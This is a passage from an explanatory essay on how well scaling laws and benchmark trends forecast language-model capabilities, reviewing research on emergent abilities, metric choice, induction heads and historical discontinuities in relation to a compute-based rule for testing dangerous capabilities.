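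Schaeffer and colleagues explain part of the irregularity on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong answers, because each gets only 20%, but incorrectly if one wrong answer gets the whole 60%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability that a larger model will give each wrong answer, as well as the right one.

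Researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed compute as models grew, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probabilities of the available answers and rescaled them to add up to one, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. A score that gives partial credit for confidence did not restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

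Schaeffer and colleagues add that these shifts do not cancel out when scores are averaged over many questions. This seems hard to reconcile with the accurate prediction of the 17-task average. One possible explanation is that Gadre and colleagues fitted their curve to the average itself, so the curve already included any steady effect of the wrong answers. The mechanism matters most for multiple-choice tests, such as those of biological knowledge. A test that requires the model to break into a server has no answer choices, but its scores may be hard to predict for other reasons.

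### One factor behind many benchmarks

Studying models that other people have already trained is a cheaper source of evidence. Finnveden and Owen extrapolated benchmark scores with straight lines and S-curves, and Owen drew on public models from several families. Comparing families is difficult because the same compute produces different levels of ability in each, depending on the data and methods their developers use.

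In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a few factors that underlie scores on many benchmarks. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the models. Two more, which emphasized reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation.

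This is some of the best evidence that general capability increases smoothly with compute, but it is clearly limited because each model family has its own line. A company that changes its training recipe moves to a new line, and it can find out where that line is only by training models with the new recipe.

Ruan and colleagues then used the factors to predict performance on harder tasks. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they worked out how the factors relate to scores on agent benchmarks, where a model has to take many actions to reach a goal. They report that this relationship precisely predicted GPT-4's scores. They also used small models to predict some abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent.

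But the GPT-4 forecast started from GPT-4's own scores on simple benchmarks, so someone had to train the model first. A company could use the method to decide whether a new model needs an expensive test. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, the company would also have to extrapolate the factors, which adds another source of error.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to models that had undergone fine-tuning and other training after pretraining. The top three factors again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends heavily on something other than that factor, compute may predict it badly even while general capability stays on trend.

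### Filling in a trend and extending it

Forecasters interpolate when they estimate a score within the range of compute that earlier models have covered, and extrapolate when they estimate one beyond that range. A company has to extrapolate to predict how its largest model yet will perform, but some of the most reassuring results are for interpolation.

Zhang and colleagues asked how well the best models do at a given amount of pretraining compute. They used thousands of models with publicly available weights to fit S-curves that 98% of the scores should fall below. Knowing how well the best models perform is useful for safety because a person who wants to misuse a model can pick the best version available. The researchers fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within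 two percentage points of the intended 98%.

The predictions failed mainly in competition mathematics, where too many new models scored above the curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold model size constant rather than compute, and developers may have trained the newer models on much more text. Still, anyone who had treated the early mathematics curve as an upper limit would have underestimated later models, which is the dangerous kind of error.

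The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so this part of the study did not test extrapolation beyond that range. Their test was lenient because even a flat line that did not depend on compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 percentage points, averaged over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curves.

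Predicting the rest of a training run from its early results is a modest form of extrapolation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's later task scores from its scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-curve from loss to score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true loss at each later stage. Its error therefore came from converting loss to score, rather than from predicting loss.

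Many of these scores varied little between models, so an error of 3.56 points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the S-curve was off by 3.6 points on average, while guessing the average score of the training models gave an error of 3.9. The S-curve also did about four times worse on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of a familiar one.

The neural network also gives a range with each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores, and they contained 77.6%. A safety team could use them to decide how much margin for error to leave, as long as the next model resembles those on which Hu and colleagues checked the ranges.

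Patel and colleagues get more information from weak models by showing them correct solutions written by experts. At each token, they record the probability the model gives the expert's choice and how uncertain the model is overall. A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognize the important steps in a solution. They report that measures built from these records roughly halved the error of forecasts across an 18-fold increase in compute.

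They also found that loss on general web text predicts task performance poorly when the models come from different developers. They ranked 18 models on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The ranking by loss had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for their best measure. This fits the view of Lourie, Cho and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they share training data. Even if compute predicts loss, a change in training data can alter how loss relates to ability.

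### When every small model scores zero

Performance is hardest to forecast on tasks that every affordable model fails. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make such tasks easier by an adjustable amount. One method gives the model the first part of a worked solution. Another gives it the whole solution with some words blanked out. A third combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that is given the solution. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help.

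The researchers fit a single S-curve whose input is β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃, where C is compute, H is the amount of help, and the β's are constants. They estimate the constants from small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do alone. Other researchers have fine-tuned small models on the task for a similar purpose.

Their main example uses Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe on between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the model at 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%. Using the third kind of hint and only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the final compute, the researchers predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Even with models of up to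 10²² FLOP included, a tenth of the final compute, the S-curve's prediction was about 14%, which was 12 points too low.

An ordinary curve can also greatly overestimate performance. Given only the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all of a set of competition mathematics problems, but that model solved 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points. Across five families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

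A standard forecast can do this badly near zero, but these errors are not typical of all tasks. In the main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model scored zero, which would be trivial to predict, and cases in which every model scored above zero, which would not need their method. Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a scaling series. The forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. When most model sizes had one run instead of three, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

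### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

All of these forecasts concern ordinary benchmarks. To test the second premise of the compute rule directly, a developer would have to predict a model's score on a dangerous-capability test before training the model, publish the prediction, and later publish the result. Outsiders cannot check forecasts meant only for a company's executives and board, as Anthropic's were under its first policy. A regulator would learn more about safety margins from even a few published forecasts and their results than from another study of an ordinary benchmark such as HellaSwag.

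Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are likely to be less accurate than forecasts of benchmark averages. A safety team wants a warning while its models still fail at the complete task, which is when their scores are least informative. The team may also have only a few tasks to test on, because a realistic hacking exercise takes a long time to build. Suppose a test has 40 independent tasks and a model has a 5% chance of solving each one. It will solve none of them about 13% of the time, and four or more about 14% of the time. The same model could therefore score 0% or 10%, and forecasts from a curve fitted to a few such scores could vary widely.

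Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. Gadre and colleagues forecast the performance of pretrained models only, but companies release models that have had further training. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, pretrained models were already close to the best scores that fine-tuned models achieved with the same compute, but they were far below them on competition mathematics and instruction following. Hacking involves long chains of reasoning, so it may well behave more like mathematics. If it does, a forecast based on pretrained models would be too low.

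Hints might help with some of this. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, though they did not try their method on safety tests. For the five-stage attack on a company, a tester could start models of different sizes with four stages complete, then three, then two, and see how success changes with size at each starting point. Testing small models would also be much cheaper. The researchers estimate that one attempt by a leading model at one of the simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, costs $3,000 to $5,000. But the tester needs a successful attempt to replay, so for an attack nobody has yet carried out, someone would first have to work out how to do it.

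## Emergent abilities and the dispute over metrics

When every small model fails a task and a larger one succeeds, a graph of the scores shows a flat line and then a steep rise. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what the rise means. Some think it reflects a real jump in ability, while others think the models improve steadily but the scoring method doesn't register the improvement until late. The dispute matters for the third premise of the compute rule, which is that no dangerous ability goes from absent to reliable within one interval between tests.

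### Abilities seen only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the debate its main definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Scores stay near random guessing until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance.

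The main examples of emergent abilities come from earlier work on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The tests used few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples precede each question. One set of problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of LaMDA models rose at 10²³ FLOP, five times as much. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models of up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models of 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better.

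An explanation of why a model cannot do something may turn out to be wrong. In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. A safety tester who had accepted their explanation would have expected larger models of the same design to keep failing.

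Some techniques for improving a model's performance also worked only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, but improved that of models trained with 10²³ FLOP. A tester who finds a technique useless on a small model may therefore wrongly leave it out of the tests for a large one.

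The thresholds varied between models. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had not, despite using less training compute. Other researchers soon achieved instruction-following in an 11-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and model design may explain such results, and they do not claim that an ability requires a specific amount of compute.

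"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also notes that steady improvement can look sudden if a long answer earns credit only when it is completely right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the falling loss could not be used to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Some of the jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model does not have to produce a long answer.

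### The ten-token answer

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion about metrics into a testable theory. They argued that the per-token error rate falls smoothly as models grow, and that researchers create the apparent jump by choosing a metric that distorts this trend.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

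| Accuracy on each token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The second and third columns describe the same outputs. The model makes half as many token errors in the second row as in the first, but the number of perfect answers rises little until accuracy on each token is already high, and then it rises a lot.

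Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about 55% of the time, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability. Wide gaps in size between models have the same effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model was sometimes completely right. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the theory predicts.

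Schaeffer et al. could not run the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they studied published results from BIG-Bench. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claims. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model puts its highest probability on the correct choice. When the researchers replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared.

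Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one series of small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

The arithmetic and image experiments show convincingly that a metric can create a jump. The BIG-Bench survey is weaker evidence that metrics created most of the jumps people had reported. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. The researchers also searched for possible emergence with a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring models. The formula gives the same value, 9, to a family of four models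 that scores 0%, 10%, 20% and 90% and to a family of ten models that climbs from 0% to 90% in even steps of ten points. The researchers acknowledge that the formula only suggests emergence, which is why they also used Wei's list.

The paper states that large models may still have emergent abilities, and that its claim covers only some of those reported. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of these abilities contested.

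### When only complete success does harm

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden under one metric and gradual under a finer one should still count as emergent. For a safety tester, the answer depends on which metric tracks the harm. If an attack requires ten commands and fails when any of them is wrong, its success rate follows the last column of the table, and the number of nearly correct commands makes no difference to the victim. The sharp metric therefore measures the danger, though the smooth one would be useful for forecasting it.

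Google DeepMind's researchers concede much of this, even though they cite the mirage theory in support of approximate continuity. They write that people often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing result, and that it is unclear whether the smoother measure can predict it. They also suspect hindsight bias, since researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing the jump. Testers can easily give credit for each correct digit in arithmetic, but for a new kind of cyberattack they would have to decide what deserves partial credit before anyone knows which parts are difficult. Even ordinary programming tests, which check whether the code works, have no obvious smooth substitute.

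Converting a smooth metric into a sharp one also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers, an average of one error per answer. The share of answers that are completely right could be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one error, to 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers. The table's figure of 35% is correct only if errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false for real models. A safety team that knew only the average accuracy per step could therefore be badly wrong about how often a complete attack would succeed.

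Some harmful tasks also allow mistakes that an exact-match test does not. If an attacker can see that a command has failed and try it again, a model with 60% accuracy per command completes the ten-command attack 17% of the time with one retry per command, and 52% with two. An exact-match test that allows no retries would give 0.6% and make the model look almost harmless. Before choosing a metric, the tester has to know which mistakes can be corrected in the real task.

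### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

Researchers can also keep the strict metric and measure it more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had a model attempt each problem up to about 100,000 times, until it succeeded once or twice, and estimated its success rate as successes divided by attempts. Small models that would score zero on a normal test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

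They fitted the law

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. It has the same form as the mirage theory's formula for perfect answers. Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the performance of one with 2.4 billion:

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
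| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The last task was a standard example of an emergent ability, and the forecast was still within a fifth of the true value. But these were short extrapolations. Each model was trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the next largest. Even the largest model succeeded less than 6% of the time, so the experiment tested only success rates well below the level at which an ability becomes reliable.

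Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, performance rose faster than the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the data. The researchers call the faster growth *accelerated emergence*. The growth is smooth, but a law fitted to the small models would still underestimate the large one's performance.

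They also proved that if success on each step of a task follows the law, success on the whole task eventually grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step limits it. So the usual explanation, that a task has many steps, may account for why an ability looks sudden on an ordinary graph, but it cannot explain accelerated emergence. The researchers suggest that competing mechanisms inside the model may be responsible, although they tested this only by fitting curves. Each task had only 20 questions, and they did not try to predict the accelerating tasks in advance.

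A safety team could use the method for a skill that a computer can check, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw. It does not work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. It would also be far too expensive for a full simulated attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt for a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

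### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found late improvement that persisted under a smoother metric. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

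Scores improved from the beginning on eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension. The other four were two broad examinations, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores gradually climbed.

For the two examinations, Du and colleagues also measured a continuous metric, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer. This probability began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain why this need not mean that the models had learned anything. A model that gives each of four answers a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that starts out confident in wrong answers can approach 0.75 by becoming less confident, without knowing any more about the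 subject. Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an overview of the debate, concludes from this that researchers have to compare a continuous metric with a sensible baseline for the task. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score might have the same explanation, although Schaeffer's team did not report testing this.

These results make forecasting hard, but they are much less of a problem for the third premise. Once the scores rose above the level of guessing, they climbed gradually, so a developer that tested often enough would have seen intermediate results. A flat score also does not prove that small models contain no useful information, as van Adrichem and colleagues showed with their hinted tests on the same kind of school mathematics.

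A developer also can't use a loss of 2.2 as a universal warning level, because the number depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models will not necessarily show further thresholds.

Researchers have also looked for abrupt changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including measures of word length and vocabulary, changed direction at about the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Scoring rules cannot explain this, but the models were small, and a shift in vocabulary is very different from a new ability. The study is mainly a reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as proof that a model has no sudden internal changes.

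### Two runs of the same recipe

Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, which assumes that a second run would give much the same result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by repeating training runs with different random seeds, which determine chance details such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data.

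In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average score both grew gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck.

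Suppose the chance that a training run produces some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes. The trend is gradual, but a developer that trains one model of each size has about a 23% chance of finding the skill only in the largest, so that it seems to appear suddenly.

The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous metric, the worst loss on any token in the answer, so the split was not the result of a strict metric. It appeared abruptly once the models had at least three layers or two attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So some models can learn a skill at a size where a typical model fails, and a study with one run per size will often place the threshold too high.

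Repeating the full training of a large language model would have been too expensive, so the researchers took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the right format. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. On the same mixture, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored about 25% or higher. The small model's copies also split in their loss on the MMLU answers, but not in their general training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster.

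Experiments on English grammar gave a similar result. Most six-layer models trained to turn statements into questions learned the correct rule and scored 100%, while some learned a wrong rule based on word order and scored 0%.

If dangerous abilities behave this way, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence about the next model than the compute rule implies. A company could train a second model with the same compute and get an ability that the first one lacked, and the rule would not require a new test because compute had not grown. How likely this is for a leading model is unknown. The addition models were tiny, the MMLU experiment repeated only a small part of training, and the skill that separated its two groups was largely a matter of format. Larger models also learned more consistently in that experiment. The danger is probably greatest for skills near the edge of what a model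 can learn, where safety teams most need reliable tests.

### How large and how common the jumps are

To support their case for approximate continuity, Google DeepMind researchers searched the literature on emergence for dramatic gains. On most tasks with a reported jump, the score rose by no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases where a single scale-up raised performance from chance to above 90%, and gave two examples. One was GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, with more than ten times the compute. The other was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, where Epoch AI's estimates suggest that compute grew about tenfold. Hindsight Neglect came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse, so it is not a typical task.

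Nobody has a good estimate of how common smaller jumps are, because researchers chose their tasks in different ways. Four of Du's 12 datasets had a threshold, and performance accelerated on five of Hu's eight tasks, but Hu's team had picked an unusual kind of task. Zhao and colleagues cite the mirage paper for the claim that 8% of the BIG-Bench breakthroughs remain emergent. That figure appears to be the remainder after removing the 92% of claims that used the two strict metrics. It does not show that the remaining jumps were real, since some of the other metrics were also nonlinear, or that all of the 92% were artefacts.

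DeepMind's search is reassuring about leaps to near-perfect performance, but the five-stage attack showed that a much smaller jump can matter when an attacker can try again.

Wide gaps between models may explain why the two dramatic rises looked like single steps. One way to check is with the mirage theory's formula, which gives the chance of a completely correct answer as e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss over all the answer's tokens. For an answer of any length, ℓ has to fall about 44-fold, from 4.6 to 0.105, for that chance to rise from 1% to 90%. A longer answer starts with a higher total loss, so the rise comes at higher compute, but it is no steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. Consistent with this later rise, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 became able to add three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and four- and five-digit numbers at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

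A 44-fold fall in loss for ten times the compute is extremely fast. If loss were inversely proportional to the square root of compute, that fall would take about 1,900 times as much compute. So a strict metric and a wide gap are not enough to produce such a leap in score. The model must also have learned the task unusually quickly. Multiple-choice scores are an exception, because they can leap after a small change in the probabilities if the right answer narrowly overtakes a wrong one on many questions at once.

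If the loss did fall this quickly and at a steady rate, a developer that multiplied its compute by ten would go from a model that scores 1% to one that scores 90%. With fourfold steps, the interval in Anthropic's former rule, successive models would score 1%, 62% and 95%. With doublings, they would score 1%, 23%, 62%, 86% and 95%. Closer spacing would give a warning before the ability became reliable, but with fourfold steps the warning would be a model that already succeeded 62% of the time. The published results cannot show whether the real curves were this regular, because they include no models between the two sizes.

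Studies that tested at close intervals have found different results. Du's team measured its largest model about once every 43 billion tokens, or nearly 60 times. The flat stretch remained, but the rise after it was gradual. In Zhao's experiments, successful and unsuccessful runs were far apart even at the same size, a gap that scaling in smaller steps can't close.

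## Reasons to expect or doubt large jumps

Score curves show how past models improved but not why, so they are weak evidence about whether the next model will jump. Other evidence comes from watching skills form inside small networks and from the history of older technologies. People have also long argued about how progress in AI works.

### A mechanism that forms suddenly

The best-understood sudden change in language models involves *in-context learning*, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces much of this ability to a simple mechanism, the *induction head*. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

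The mechanism needs two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just processed another "Mrs". The first head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". The second head, the induction head, attends to "Dursley" because of that record and makes the model more likely to predict it next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

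Olsson and her co-authors followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, never gained much in-context learning. In the other models, the change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

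To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the models so that a single head could also use the token before the one it was examining. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed heads from small trained models. In those with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers did not remove heads from them and had only 15 snapshots of their training. Some other change, such as learning to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same timing in transformers trained on a narrower task, where the loss dropped suddenly to near zero as the heads formed.

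Sudden changes can still follow a mathematical law. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. A developer with such a law for a dangerous skill could predict when the jump would come, but this law covers only one mechanism in a simplified network.

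Induction heads show that a broadly useful ability can form in a short stretch of training. But in large models, this happens in the first 1–2% of the run. A tester who compared finished models would see no jump, because every model with at least two layers ends up with about the same score. The finding also doesn't show that a complicated activity such as hacking depends on any single mechanism.

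### Grokking and hidden preparation

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. For example, a network might train repeatedly on half the entries of an addition table. It soon gets those entries right but fails on the others. After a long period with no visible improvement, its accuracy on the others jumps.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a different kind of sudden success, in networks trained on each example only once. At first, these networks do badly on both training and test examples. They gradually build internal features that do not yet improve their performance, and then suddenly become able to do the whole task.

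In both cases, a flat test score is little help in judging how close a network is to succeeding. A tester who could measure the hidden features might get a warning, but would have to know which features to look for. Both results come from small, self-contained tasks. Grokking also requires many passes over the same data, whereas developers usually train language models on most of their text only once or a few times. Neither result gives much reason to expect a model to improve suddenly and simultaneously at law, biology and programming.

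### Many small jumps under a smooth average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if individual skills appear suddenly, because the smooth curve is the sum of many small drops. They assume that a model's abilities consist of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, each of which the model has either learned or not. They also assume that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

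Suppose the kth quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that each quantum reduces the loss on its tokens by the same amount. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L = a + c·n^(−α)

where a and c are constants. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and loss falls along the kind of curve that scaling studies find.

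The researchers first tested this on artificial data. Each input was a string of zeros and ones, and its first 500 digits identified one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits among the remaining 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped steeply. These drops came at different times, roughly from the most common subtask to the least, so the average loss fell smoothly.

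The results were less clear for real language models. Michaud's team tracked the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a series of public models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if several quanta help with the same token, but a gradual process with no quanta could also explain it. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may have been due to chance, as the repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues suggest.

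If the theory is right, the loss curve gives almost no warning about a single skill. With the exponent measured for Pythia, α = 0.083, the thousandth quantum helps with about one token in 22,000. If learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by about 0.0002, roughly one-eightieth of the error in the accurate loss forecast by Gadre and colleagues. The number of sudden gains also grows with scale. When a model that has learned 10,000 quanta doubles in size, it learns another 10,000, but the part of the loss that training can remove falls by only about 6%.

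Under this theory, individual skills can therefore appear abruptly while general capability improves smoothly. Performance jumps on a task that depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the order, and rises gradually on a task whose quanta are far apart. The theory treats quanta as independent, but Michaud and his co-authors acknowledge that some may depend on others. If many skills depend on a prerequisite the model lacks, learning it could soon give the model all of them.

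The researchers also suggest forecasting a skill from how often it would help to predict the training text. In their model, a skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. A developer could make the skill appear earlier without using more compute, by adding text that exercises it, so forecasts would have to account for changes in the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) casts doubt on the rule. Its Domino model also treats skills as discrete but doesn't assume that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, and its predictions seem to fit published scaling laws better. So even if skills are discrete, their frequency may not predict when they will appear.

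### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in other technologies and measures each one by how many years early it came. Suppose progress had been running at two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity.

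The group called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and moderate if it was worth 10 to 100. It called one *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell outside any plausible continuation, which is a subjective judgment. In 38 trends it found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. As Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains, ten events produced those 14:

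| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
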